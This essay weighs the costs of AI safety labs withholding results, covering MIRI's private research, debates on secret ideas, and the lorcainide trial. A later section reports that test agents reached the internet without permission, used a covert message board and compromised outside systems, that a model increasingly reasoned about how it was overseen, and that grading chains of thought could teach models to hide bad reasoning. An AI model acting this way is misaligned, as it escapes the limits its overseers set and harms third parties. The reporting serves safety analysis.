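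### Knowledge that a person could rebuild

In *Truly Part Of You* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed testing whether you understand an idea by asking whether you could work it out again if you forgot it. Someone who believes that light is waves only because a physicist told them so would have to ask the physicist again. Yudkowsky also imagined a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who copies this without understanding it won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble. Similarly, a researcher who has only read about a detector for hidden reasoning may be able to run it but not to repair it when it fails on a new model.

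Rediscovery is a stricter test when the researcher also has to find the question. Yudkowsky thought he could prove Pythagoras' theorem again if he forgot every proof of it, but he was less sure he would notice there was a theorem to prove if he forgot the theorem too. A student who rederives a published result passes only the easier test, because the paper states the question. Someone who rediscovers a withheld result may have had to find the question as well.

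Students who rederive a known result also can't be sure how much they are remembering. A reader who commented on *Truly Part Of You* had worked out the quadratic formula from scratch to help a daughter, but couldn't tell how much faint memories had helped. This problem doesn't arise with a withheld result, because people outside the organisation have never seen it.

These are real advantages, but Yudkowsky's advice was to take a thought that came from outside and "make sure it comes from inside as well", not to remain ignorant of it. A reader can do that by putting the paper away and trying to rebuild the result. ARENA, a course that trains AI safety engineers, has participants rebuild published results in code and gives them worked solutions to check against.

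### What experiments on teaching have found

Research on teaching gives little support to leaving beginners alone with a problem. In *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006) attributed the difficulty to limited working memory. People can hold only about four to seven new items in it, and can probably work with only two or three. Searching for a solution uses up this capacity, so someone can search for a long time and learn very little. Experts avoid the limit by drawing on what they already know. Expert chess players who glimpse a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than novices, but they have no such advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that it may be a mistake to teach beginners a science by having them imitate scientists, who rely on knowledge that beginners lack.

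*Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of 164 studies. In 108 of them, some learners received explicit teaching while others had to discover the material with no guidance or feedback. The taught learners did better by an average of 0.38 standard deviations, so a typical unaided learner did better than only about 35 per cent of the taught group. In the other 56, learners who had help with discovery, such as regular feedback or prompts to explain their reasoning, did better than the comparison groups by 0.30 standard deviations.

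Alfieri and colleagues found that unaided discovery put adults at a smaller disadvantage (0.26 standard deviations) than adolescents (0.53), and that learners of computer skills showed no reliable disadvantage. The disadvantage was much larger in studies from leading journals (0.67) than in unpublished studies (0.01), so journals may have favoured striking results. Even so, they found no age group that learned more without help.

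Manu Kapur, who studies learning at ETH Zurich, has shown that it can help students to attempt a problem before they have the tools to solve it. In his method, *productive failure*, a teacher explains the solution afterwards. *Productive Failure* (Kapur and Roll, 2023) describes an experiment with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore. Some students, working in groups, had forty minutes to invent a measure of how consistently three footballers had scored over twenty years. Each group produced about six ideas, but none arrived at the standard deviation, the usual measure. Their teacher then compared the ideas and worked through the standard solution. The other students learned about the standard deviation first and tackled the football problem afterwards.

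On a test the next day, the students who had struggled first were better at explaining why the formula works and at applying the idea to a kind of problem they had not studied, and they were no worse at calculating a standard deviation. Students who had produced more ideas did better.

A later meta-analysis, which Kapur co-wrote, covered 166 comparisons and more than 12,000 participants. It found that struggling first improved understanding and the ability to apply it by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Kapur has an interest in his own method, but he said in Education Week (2024) that lessons which don't guide students through the struggle don't improve their performance. The meta-analysis also found that teaching first worked better for general skills that apply across subjects. Much of what a junior researcher needs to learn, such as when to abandon an approach, is probably that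 kind of skill.

Experience changes how much help people need. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and three colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. People who knew little about a subject learned about 0.5 standard deviations more with a lot of support than with little, while people who knew a lot learned about 0.4 more with little support. The difference was largest in higher education. An experienced researcher may therefore learn a good deal from working on a withheld problem with little help, but the training argument is mainly about newcomers.

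Education researchers still disagree about how much discovery belongs in science lessons. Critics complain that many of the favourable classroom studies had no comparison group, according to The Hechinger Report's *Two groups of scholars revive the debate over inquiry vs direct instruction*. *Let's talk evidence* (de Jong, Lazonder and colleagues, 2023) defends discovery, but it argues for combining it with direct teaching, not for lessons in which students never hear the answer.

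This research is an imperfect guide to a project that lasts months. The experiments typically tested whether people had learned something their teachers already knew, often after a few hours of work. Nobody has randomly assigned young researchers either to rediscover results or to read about them, and then compared their careers.

### The missing correction

Kapur's students didn't find the standard deviation, but they learned from their failure because a teacher then showed them what they had missed. Someone who works on a withheld problem doesn't get that explanation. Outsiders who try and fail to detect hidden reasoning won't find out which of their ideas came closest to the company's method. Those who succeed at least have a method that works, but an estimate of the training benefit has to include everyone who tried and gave up.

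People can still struggle with a problem after its solution is published. A supervisor can describe the question to a newcomer, let them work on it for two weeks instead of six months, and then hand over the paper. This is close to productive failure as Kapur designed it. A company's account of its own failed attempts could also be useful teaching material if it explained what went wrong. *A Framework for Learning From Erroneous Examples and Meta-Analysis of Empirical Research* (2025) found that people learn more from examples of mistakes when they are given an explanation or prompted to work one out.

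A project at MIRI shows what junior researchers can learn while their supervisor withholds results from them. From September 2022, Nate Soares loosely supervised a small team trying to understand how advanced AI systems might think. He kept most of his detailed ideas from the team because he thought the ideas were close to insights that could make AI more capable. Thomas Kwa, a team member, explains in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) that Soares thought the team members could do good work without his ideas if they were good at research, and that they were too unlikely to succeed for sharing to be worth the risk.

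Three members gave detailed accounts of the year, and all were disappointed with the research but felt they had learned something. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. Peter Barnett felt he had become much better at thinking about alignment and could now often see why Soares would expect a proposal to fail. Kwa said he had learned to think more concretely but had learned very little from the directions the team abandoned.

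Accounts by Gillen, Kwa and Barnett suggest that the team learned most when Soares corrected them. Gillen particularly valued the last few months, when Soares pointed out where their research was going wrong. Kwa complained of a severe lack of feedback, since Soares met the team only about one week in six. Barnett said they often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising, and guessed that he may have wanted to test whether they could find good directions without him.

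Secrecy also kept other people from correcting the team. They needed permission to share anything that came from Soares, and his ideas were so hard to separate from their own that they had little incentive to share anything. When they eventually discussed the project with an outside researcher, Kwa heard about enough problems that he would have left sooner had he known.

The team also came across a problem that MIRI had already written about publicly. Gillen was designing a simple imaginary agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Barnett pointed out that the agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To fix this, they had to let it model its own future planning, which led them to one of the problems behind *logical induction*, MIRI's published method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Gillen came to understand and respect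 that work much more. If MIRI had withheld it, he would have struggled in the same way but had nothing to compare his ideas with.

These are a few people's recollections, and there was no second team with access to Soares's ideas. Kwa thought such access would probably have helped but wasn't sure. Soares replied that he had agreed to the project reluctantly, after warning that he didn't want to give it much of his attention, so some of its problems may have come from a lack of time rather than secrecy.

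### Research without an answer key

A defender of the training argument can reply that real research has no answer key. Researchers have to learn when to trust a result that nobody can confirm for them, and they won't learn this if they can always look up the answer.

They do get feedback from their experiments, though. Kapur's students could check a proposed measure against their own sense of which footballer was steadiest. A team that builds a detector can try it on a model they have trained to hide its reasoning. The lack of an answer key is therefore a smaller handicap in experimental work than in theoretical work like MIRI's, where a mistaken idea can survive for months. But this isn't a reason to prefer rediscovery to other research, because newcomers who want to practise without an answer key can work on an unsolved problem, and if they succeed, the field also gains a new result.

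People may also work harder when they think a result will be new. Few would spend six months on an exercise, and the hope of a discovery may keep someone working through the dull parts. This too is an advantage of any original project. This motivation may fade if withholding becomes common, because outsiders will start to suspect that a company already has the answer.

Rediscovery therefore has a training benefit only to the extent that it teaches researchers more than their next-best project would have. Suppose that rediscovering the detection method makes the two outsiders 10 per cent more productive for three years. That is worth 7.2 researcher-months (2 × 36 × 0.1). If the company had published, the outsiders would have spent the 11 researcher-months on another project. If that project had made them 8 per cent more productive over the same three years, the gain would have been about 5.8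 researcher-months. The training benefit of rediscovery is then only 1.4 researcher-months, which offsets about an eighth of the duplicated labour. If they would have learned more from the other project, the training argument counts against rediscovery.

A shortage of skilled researchers makes duplicated work more wasteful, but it also makes training more valuable. The shortage may be worst among people who can supervise. Soares was happy to give the MIRI team money but reluctant to give it his attention. When supervisors have so little time, people they will never meet can still learn some of their corrections from a good paper.

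### Credit and morale

A year without a paper can also set back a junior researcher's career. When Kwa looked for new collaborators after the MIRI project, he particularly wanted people with a relevant doctorate or two papers at leading machine learning conferences.

Rediscovering a withheld result can earn a researcher more credit than rediscovering a published one. Scientists usually give most of the credit to whoever publishes first, so an outsider who finds a withheld result can still publish it as new. But if the company publishes a month before the outsider, the outsider loses much of the credit, even if the company had kept the result to itself for a year. If the company waits until the outsider has published and then says it already knew the result, some readers will think less of the paper, and a student would find it hard to challenge the claim.

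Junior staff at the organisation that withholds the result may lose more. Clifford Cocks, the new recruit at GCHQ, waited 24 years for public credit.

Learning about an earlier discovery can also be encouraging. Alfred Russel Wallace was collecting specimens for a living in South-East Asia when Darwin's friends presented his theory of natural selection alongside Darwin's, without consulting him. When he found out, he wrote home that he was delighted to have had letters from Darwin and Joseph Hooker, two of England's most eminent naturalists. The joint presentation gave him a standing among scientists that he might not have gained so quickly alone, although most people came to think of the theory as Darwin's.

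A junior researcher today could take similar encouragement from learning that an experienced team had reached the same result. The match would be good evidence of the junior's judgement, and if the team shared its details, the junior would also get the correction the project had lacked. An offhand "we tried that last year" is probably worse for morale than either silence or full disclosure, because the junior learns that the idea wasn't new but not whether it was right.

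## Whether the withheld results were worth much

Every argument so far rests on the assumption that the withheld results were worth finding. Some people reject this because they think safety organisations mostly withheld ideas that would have helped nobody. On this view, neither the secrecy nor the repetition did much harm.

If a withheld result is worthless, two terms drop out of the formula for the field's loss. The delay does no damage, because nobody would have used the result sooner, and a second finding has no benefit. The duplicated labour still counts, because outsiders can spend 12 researcher-months on the idea before they learn that it is useless.

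Outsiders can't inspect results that are still secret, so they have to rely on people who have seen some of them. Most of those who have spoken about the results' value worked at MIRI.

### MIRI's assessments of its own work

When MIRI announced its nondisclosure policy in *2018 Update*, Nate Soares wrote that MIRI's insights at the time "just aren't that practically useful". He guessed that most people outside the institute would find the new research of academic interest at best, and said its optimisation methods wouldn't be sorting cat pictures any time soon.

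Soares didn't mean the work was worthless. Many people at MIRI thought it mattered a great deal in practice, because they counted becoming less confused about alignment as practical progress. Some hoped it would eventually let them attack every basic problem in the field. Soares also made the remark while arguing against publishing, and keeping research private is easier to justify if readers wouldn't have used it.

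Judging theory by its practical use is harsh. Machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction either, but Jeremy Gillen came to respect it once his own project led him to the same problem. A few readers might have come to respect MIRI's unpublished theory in the same way.

By December 2020 MIRI's leaders had lost most of their hope in the research they had begun in 2017. Soares wrote in MIRI's review of that year that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A year earlier, MIRI had described steady progress but disappointing concrete results. Soares didn't know whether to blame the way MIRI had carried out the project, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. He and many others still had some hope in the theory, and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

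This is stronger evidence than the 2018 remark, because MIRI had little to gain from telling its donors that its main project didn't work. The project had been its largest focus for several years, and the institute spent a little over $7.4 million on all its activities in 2020. But Soares was judging the project by whether it could, in time, put the first human-level AI systems on a foundation that people could align. Research that fails that test can still contain a lemma or a piece of software that would have saved someone else a month.

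A MIRI employee, speaking personally, gave a similar verdict in an online discussion of the institute's 2025 fundraiser. The employee thought a "research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The push had involved many people and a speculative idea that might have turned out to be amazing. The dates don't fit the project that began in 2017 very well, since MIRI was already scaling it back by the end of 2020. The employee may have meant the attempt to rescue that project, or a separate one.

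In the same discussion, a critic asked MIRI for a list of its projects, the hours spent on each, and some indication of what the secret ones had achieved. The employee replied that MIRI preferred donors who would pay for a variety of long shots without a detailed justification of each. Outsiders therefore can't check the three brief verdicts they have on several years of work, all of which came from people with a stake in MIRI.

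### What a private team produced

Thomas Kwa's account of his year on Soares's team, in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, gives far more detail. The team first asked how existing alignment proposals would fail at the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a moment when an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations much better than its good behaviour does. They later studied idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. They usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, decided it was intractable or wasn't what they wanted, and dropped it.

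Some of their work was on older AI programs that reason with explicit rules. They built a solver for logic problems from scratch and read a few papers, but Kwa never got a good idea of why most research of that kind had failed. He thought they should have paid more attention to the modern work that grew out of it.

The team kept Soares's ideas inside what Kwa called an "info bubble", for fear that other safety researchers would pick up his way of thinking and that it would then spread to OpenAI. (Soares has since said that he left decisions about sharing to Vivek Hebbar, the member who had arranged the project with him, and that he tried to make this clear to the others.)

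Kwa later estimated, roughly, a 15 per cent chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI. If it was, he gave it a 15 per cent chance of spreading even if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if its members talked to many people without publishing. The chance of harm was therefore between about 2 and 7.5 per cent. Earlier in the project he would have put the chance that it was useful at 45 per cent, which makes the chance of harm about 7 to 22.5 per cent. His estimate of the danger fell only because he had come to think less of the ideas. If the ideas were so weak that withholding them did little harm, secrecy probably didn't provide much protection either.

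Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was the outside researcher whose objections came too late. He mainly argued that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for its members to expect easy discoveries. He could probably have made this objection in the first month, from a general outline that revealed none of Soares's ideas.

Kwa had joined partly because he hoped that Soares understood ways for alignment to fail that everyone else was neglecting. But the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another nonprofit, was already thinking about them. One was the difficulty of translating between an AI system's concepts and a person's. ARC had published a long report on that problem in December 2021, nine months before the team started. This overlap with public work makes the withheld results less valuable, because the field would have had much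 of them anyway. It also suggests that Soares had picked problems that mattered.

Other members had a higher opinion of the project. Hebbar was still excited about a direction he had started on in June 2023, which he said wouldn't have existed without Soares's guidance. Peter Barnett thought he had learned a view of the alignment problem that nobody could get from MIRI's public writing alone. He wasn't sure the view was correct, but if it was, he thought the project's kind of technical research might be nearly the only kind that helped.

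None of them could assess everything Soares had withheld, because he had withheld most of it from them too. Kwa said he had never heard parts of Soares's thinking about the sharp left turn. Kwa's account is good evidence that the team achieved little, but weak evidence about the ideas Soares kept to himself.

### Ideas that nobody can test

Beren Millidge, who had worked at Conjecture, argued in August 2023 that secret ideas are usually overrated. He accepted the case for secrecy when he entered the field but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice. People had often told him they had an idea too dangerous to share. When he later learned what it was, he repeatedly found that it had been in the machine learning literature for years, with very mixed results.

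Millidge thought this happened for understandable reasons. Someone has an idea that would be important if it worked. They don't test it, because testing is laborious and other safety researchers may disapprove of work that could speed up AI. Since they don't plan to pursue the idea, they also have little reason to search the literature thoroughly to see whether it is new. Colleagues who haven't heard the idea can't object to it. Having knowledge so powerful that it must be kept secret also raises a person's status. Millidge compared this to a market in which nobody can bet against an asset, so its price stays too high.

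He wanted people to call an idea dangerous only if it had no implications for safety and they had strong evidence that it advanced AI more than the median NeurIPS paper, worked on real systems at scale, and wasn't already known to the machine learning community. But he thought that someone who found a way to train models a hundred times faster should generally keep it to themselves.

MIRI's history fits part of this argument. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled in the 2018 post that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although the work involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering.

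But Millidge was writing mainly about ideas for making AI more capable, and many withheld safety results are different. If a company discovers that its monitoring software misses one kind of cheating, it has already tested the finding on its own systems, and nobody gains status by boasting about it. The company may still have misunderstood the cause, and outsiders could have pointed that out. Millidge also relied on his own experiences and gave neither examples nor a count. The people who told him their secrets may have been those whose secrets were least valuable.

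### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that Millidge's conditions might have been an improvement where Millidge worked but would be a poor general rule.

He began with a researcher's decision about what to say, to whom, and in what setting. If AI can't transform the world until someone makes a major conceptual change, the most dangerous information would be what that change is. Somebody has probably proposed it already, and it didn't catch on because nobody had shown that it worked, or because it sounded implausible or confusing. An unknown researcher who repeats the proposal probably does no harm, even if it is right, because unknown researchers make such claims all the time and nobody listens. Repeating it might do harm if the researcher were a leading figure giving a keynote speech, controlled research funding, explained things unusually well,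 or released code that let anyone use the idea.

Byrnes also rejected the requirement that an idea already work at scale. He imagined a world that had modern aircraft but no rockets. For a long time rockets wouldn't work at all, because components such as rocket fuel didn't exist yet, and early working rockets would be far worse than aircraft. Inventing the fuel would be important progress, but a comparison with the best aircraft wouldn't reveal it. He thought obscure theoretical neuroscientists were doing the most dangerous AI research on earth, because a full understanding of the brain would be a recipe for transformative AI. Each of them was supplying a small piece of that understanding that did nothing impressive by itself.

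On the condition about safety, Byrnes preferred to ask whether capabilities researchers would find and publish the idea anyway before AI became transformative. If so, it might make sense to keep quiet and work on something else until they did, even if the idea had some use for safety. There was probably other important safety work to do in the meantime, and waiting was also a good plan if the idea turned out to be wrong. Byrnes said this depended on the details in many ways. He also acknowledged that Millidge had been closer to mainstream capabilities research than he had, at a company that, as Byrnes understood it, wanted to lead in parts of it.

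Byrnes is right that an idea can be valuable even if it is already in print or nobody has made it work, but that doesn't mean many secret ideas are highly valuable. Most untested ideas fail, and a researcher who shares an idea with nobody has little chance of finding out whether it works. Oddly, his advice about waiting also relies on somebody else rediscovering the idea, and safety researchers who could have used it have to wait too.

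### Whether secrecy lowered the quality

If Millidge is right, the low quality of secret research may be a result of the secrecy. Poor results would then not show that secrecy did little harm. Suppose an idea is worth two researcher-months to the field after a year in private, but would have been worth 20 if outsiders had criticised it from the start. Someone who values the idea as it stands will put the loss at two researcher-months, but the field has lost the 20 it would have gained if the idea had been developed in the open.

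Kwa thought his team had been too cautious. He would have preferred to work in public until the team began to produce impressive results, and then go private, since a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once. He also blamed the members' inexperience and the difficulty of communicating with Soares, among other things. Gillen thought communication problems had roughly halved the team's speed but found the secrecy rules basically reasonable.

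The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued more broadly against secrecy in a 1989 essay on military technology. He said that outside experts can't point out a secret project's mistakes or help settle its disputes, so the people in charge tend to decide in whatever way suits them. He thought a secret project could do well for a few years, while its staff kept the habits they had learned in open research, but that the damage would grow with time. He gave few examples, and it isn't obvious that organisations such as the NSA became worse at their work over decades of secrecy.

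Small groups at IBM and GCHQ made discoveries in private that outsiders later found to be correct and important, which counts against the view that secrecy ruins research. But they had a great advantage over MIRI because cryptographers can check much of their own work. Clifford Cocks could encrypt a number and see whether it decrypted properly, and IBM's team could try its attack on its own cipher. MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about abstract questions, and people often need someone else to point out their confusion. Secrecy probably does the most damage to this kind of research.

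Nobody knows how much better MIRI's private research would have been if it had been done openly. The employee who dismissed the 2020/2021 push also called MIRI's earlier work on the theory of agents a clear success, and said many of its ideas had become foundational to how people discuss agency. MIRI had published much of that earlier work, but ideas can only become part of a wider discussion if people know about them, and the private projects were also riskier.

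### Why the known secrets are mostly failures

Kwa became less worried about sharing most of his team's work after the team had gone a year without producing anything impressive. This is sensible, but it biases the evidence, because researchers who withhold results for fear of the consequences will speak more freely about projects that failed than about those that worked. Someone who judged secret cryptography in 1985 by what its practitioners had revealed would not have known about GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography or IBM's attack.

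This bias probably doesn't hide a great success at MIRI. The institute has since put much of its effort into policy work and a book warning the public about AI, which would be a strange choice if it were privately close to solving the technical problem. The claim that little was lost is therefore fairly convincing for MIRI's withheld research, though knowing that an approach failed would have had some value.

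It is harder to defend as a claim about withheld results in general, even if most of them are worthless. Suppose organisations have withheld 100 results. Ninety-five have no value, four would each save outsiders three researcher-months, and one would prevent a failure as bad as losing 500. The field has lost the equivalent of 512 researcher-months, 500 of them from one result. Someone who examined ten results at random would have a 90 per cent chance of missing that one and a 58 per cent chance of finding nothing useful. The MIRI employee similarly described the institute's strategy as many failed attempts and "the occasional home run".

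### What the large developers know

MIRI's private research also has little in common with what the largest AI companies withhold. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that the company hadn't published most of its safety work, and that much of that work dealt with practical risks such as abuse, biological weapons and hidden instructions that hijack a model. *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025), the MATS researcher's essay on safety hoarding, presents his comments alongside those of other current and former staff. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought the company published most of its research on existential risk, though he acknowledged that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution.

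If that is typical, the companies are withholding unsolved problems that outsiders, such as university groups, could work on if they knew about them.

These companies can also observe things that nobody else can. In March 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of versions of its model o3 from different stages of training. As training went on, the model had reasoned more and more about how people might be grading or overseeing it. Outsiders have only the finished model, so they could notice this habit but couldn't trace how it developed. OpenAI had published part of this work earlier, and there is no sign that it deliberately held back the rest.

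Mistakes in training are even harder to rediscover. Anthropic has reported that, while training Claude Mythos Preview, it accidentally let its grading system see the model's chain of thought in about 8 per cent of episodes. A model trained this way may learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching bad behaviour. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* noted that the same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. It estimated that a few hours' work should have been enough to notice the error, for instance by inspecting 100 random samples of what the grader saw. At a rate of 8 per cent, 100 samples have over a 99.9 per cent chance of including at least one affected episode (1 − 0.92^100).

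Outsiders could do this analysis only because Anthropic had disclosed the error. OpenAI has reported similar accidents with several of its own models, and Redwood Research examined the company's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with its analysis. But a company that discloses a mistake won't necessarily learn from it. Anthropic had already reported a separate, much smaller error of the same kind in Claude Opus 4.6, and still didn't catch the larger one in time to protect Mythos Preview.

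### A warning that OpenAI had in May

The 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a better test of what an earlier disclosure would have changed. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's teams had seen signs of trouble about two months before the company said anything publicly. An agent was using an improvised message board, and some agents were accessing the internet without permission.

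| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains access to outside systems during a test; nobody notices |
| April | The earliest of three further incidents at Anthropic |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert at OpenAI; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
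| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident; OpenAI reveals what its team saw in May |

It isn't clear that anyone at OpenAI chose to withhold the observation. The team may not have thought it important, and the staff on call in June saw no need to stop the evaluation even after the alert. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The people who had this finding evidently underestimated it, so it would be unwise to rely on a company's own judgement that its unpublished findings have little value.

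Anthropic responded to the July disclosure by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and nine days later it announced three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the models had compromised the systems of three organisations. The earliest of the three incidents was in April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic found a fourth, from January, only after searching about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet*.

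If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, Anthropic could have started its review about eight weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent at least two of the four incidents, but the affected organisations would have learned about them earlier, and Anthropic could have improved its defences before running more tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection. It has since added explicit limits to the instructions it gives models, started checking that test environments are sealed, and introduced monitoring that can intervene during a test.

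It is harder to say whether a warning would have prevented the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff already had the information they needed to stop the evaluation and decided not to. But they would probably have found it harder to let it continue on 27 June if OpenAI had told its competitors a month earlier that its agents were getting out.

A public account of how the agents had reached the internet might have helped attackers, but other developers didn't need it. Anthropic's incidents had a different cause, a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. A one-line message advising other companies to check their logs would have been enough.

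## What is lost when failed attempts go unreported

Leaving a failed approach unreported can waste other teams' time, even if the approach itself is useless, because an idea that occurred to one team will probably occur to others. If they find nothing about it in the literature, they can't tell whether nobody has tried it or several teams have tried it and dropped it without publishing.

An unreported failure can also be repeated indefinitely. Outsiders who rediscover a withheld success usually publish it, so nobody has to find it again, but those who repeat a withheld failure have as little reason to write it up as the first team had. Suppose a team finds that an approach doesn't work and tells nobody. If one new team a year then spends 12 researcher-months on the same approach and doesn't report the result either, the field loses 60 researcher-months over five years, and more teams may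 still try it.

Reporting a failed attempt can spare later teams from repeating it only if they hear about the failure and believe it. Hidden failures in AI safety are hard to count, and their consequences are even harder to trace, but medicine has a well-documented case of a bad result that went unreported for thirteen years.

### The lorcainide trial

In the 1970s doctors found that the local anaesthetic lidocaine suppressed arrhythmias (disturbances of the heart's rhythm). Arrhythmias often precede an early death after a heart attack, so it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives. Around 1980 a team in Nottingham tested another anti-arrhythmic drug, lorcainide, on 95 patients with suspected heart attacks. John Hampton, the team's senior member, described the trial in a 2015 article for the James Lind Library, which documents the history of testing medical treatments.

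The team randomly assigned patients to lorcainide or a placebo and followed them for six weeks to see whether the drug reduced serious arrhythmias. It did, but 9 of the 48 patients on lorcainide died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. This didn't particularly worry the team, because about a tenth of all the patients had died, as expected, and the team saw no pattern in the causes of death. They also followed the accepted rule that an unplanned finding is only a hypothesis for later studies to test.

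That rule works only if people who might run later studies hear about the hypothesis. The Lancet immediately rejected the paper on Hampton's lorcainide trial, as did two or three cardiology journals. The manufacturer dropped the drug for commercial reasons, cardiologists became more interested in drugs that dissolve clots, and Hampton's team forgot about the trial until someone mentioned it over coffee in 1993. The leading journals rejected the paper again, and the team found a publisher only after adding the words "publication bias" to the title.

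By then other researchers had shown that related drugs were killing people. In one large trial, 60 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died of arrhythmias or other heart problems, compared with 21 of the 743 who took a placebo. Teo, Yusuf and Furberg (1993) concluded that routine use of class I anti-arrhythmics, which include all three drugs, was associated with higher mortality after a heart attack. Doctors had prescribed drugs in this class widely throughout the 1980s. *Reporting bias in medical research* quotes the Nottingham team as writing in 1993 that earlier publication "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead". The review also quotes a book by Moore that put the death toll above American combat losses in wars such as Korea and Vietnam.

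The deaths were a stronger warning than the team had realised. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* gives the difference in deaths a p-value of 0.01, so a gap at least that large would arise about one time in a hundred if the drug had no effect on survival. The evidence that lorcainide reduced severe arrhythmias was also weaker than it looked. By the sixth week, half of the lorcainide group had died or left the study. Only 2 of the remaining 24 had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, but this comparison leaves out any patients the drug had killed.

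Still, publication might not have saved many lives. Chalmers (2015), in *The true lorcainide story*, pointed out that reviews of other trials had shown by the late 1980s that anti-arrhythmic drugs were likely to be lethal, and doctors kept using them anyway. Hampton thought his small trial would have strengthened those reviews, but two of them, judging by their titles, covered only lidocaine and might have left his trial out. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Holman's argument that drug companies' financial interests had badly distorted research on these drugs, which might also have limited the trial's influence.

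Nobody set out to keep the lorcainide result secret, but the case shows that a result left unreported for any reason can contain a warning that matters to people using a related method. An AI company might similarly find that a training technique reduces one kind of bad behaviour but causes something worse on a measure it hadn't planned to study, and drop the technique without telling anyone. Other companies could go on using close variants.

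### How much one failure shows

The value of a reported failure depends on how good a test the attempt was. Suppose researchers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a research direction is sound, meaning that someone could make it work. A team tries it and fails. An unsound direction always fails, but a sound one can fail too, if the team makes mistakes or gives up early. If a sound direction would have succeeded 90 per cent of the time in this team's hands, the chance that it is sound is now

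0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1 per cent

If a sound direction would have succeeded only half the time, the chance is

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5 per cent

Suppose that an attempt takes 12 researcher-months and a success would be worth 600. After the good test, a second attempt of the same quality has about a 1 per cent chance of success, so it is worth about 6 researcher-months on average. That is half of what it takes, so there is little point in trying again. After the poor test, the chance is 2.6 per cent and the attempt is worth about 16 researcher-months, so trying again is reasonable.

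A second team may also do a better job than the first. The last column of the table gives the chance of success for a second attempt thorough enough to succeed 90 per cent of the time if the direction is sound.

| Chance that the first attempt would have succeeded if the direction were sound | Chance that the direction is sound, after the failure | Chance that a thorough second attempt succeeds |
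|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 8.2% |

In the bottom row, the first team's attempt was so weak that its failure barely lowers a thorough team's chance of success, from 9 per cent to 8.2 per cent.

These figures assume that the second team won't fail for the same reason as the first, such as a model too small for the effect to appear. To avoid this, the second team needs to know what the first one tried, how long it spent, what would have counted as success and where the work failed. They can't work out which row of the table they are in if they hear only that the first team tried it and it didn't work.

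### What outsiders know about MIRI's failed project

Soares gave three possible explanations for MIRI's failed search for new foundations for machine learning: poor execution, a difficult domain and a flawed theory. These have very different implications for anyone with a similar idea. If the theory was flawed, even a much better team should not pursue it. If MIRI executed it badly, the failure was a weak test and a better team should consider trying again. If the domain is difficult, the decision depends on whether the new team has more time or better tools.

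MIRI explained in its 2020 review that its leaders also gave up partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left. That is a good reason for them to stop, but it gives little evidence about whether the theory was sound. Someone who expected advanced AI to arrive later could have accepted everything MIRI reported and carried on with the same research.

Most of what outsiders know about the project's content comes from a few paragraphs in Nate Soares's 2018 post. The new foundations were meant to replace gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly making small adjustments to their numbers, and to apply just as broadly. MIRI was also looking for parts of thinking that a computer could carry out transparently, without returning to old-fashioned rule-based AI, and was experimenting with deeper alignment problems than any previously put into software.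 Staff wrote much of their code in the programming language Haskell and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that sorts expressions by the kind of thing they stand for. Benya Fallenstein had started a predecessor of this work about three years earlier.

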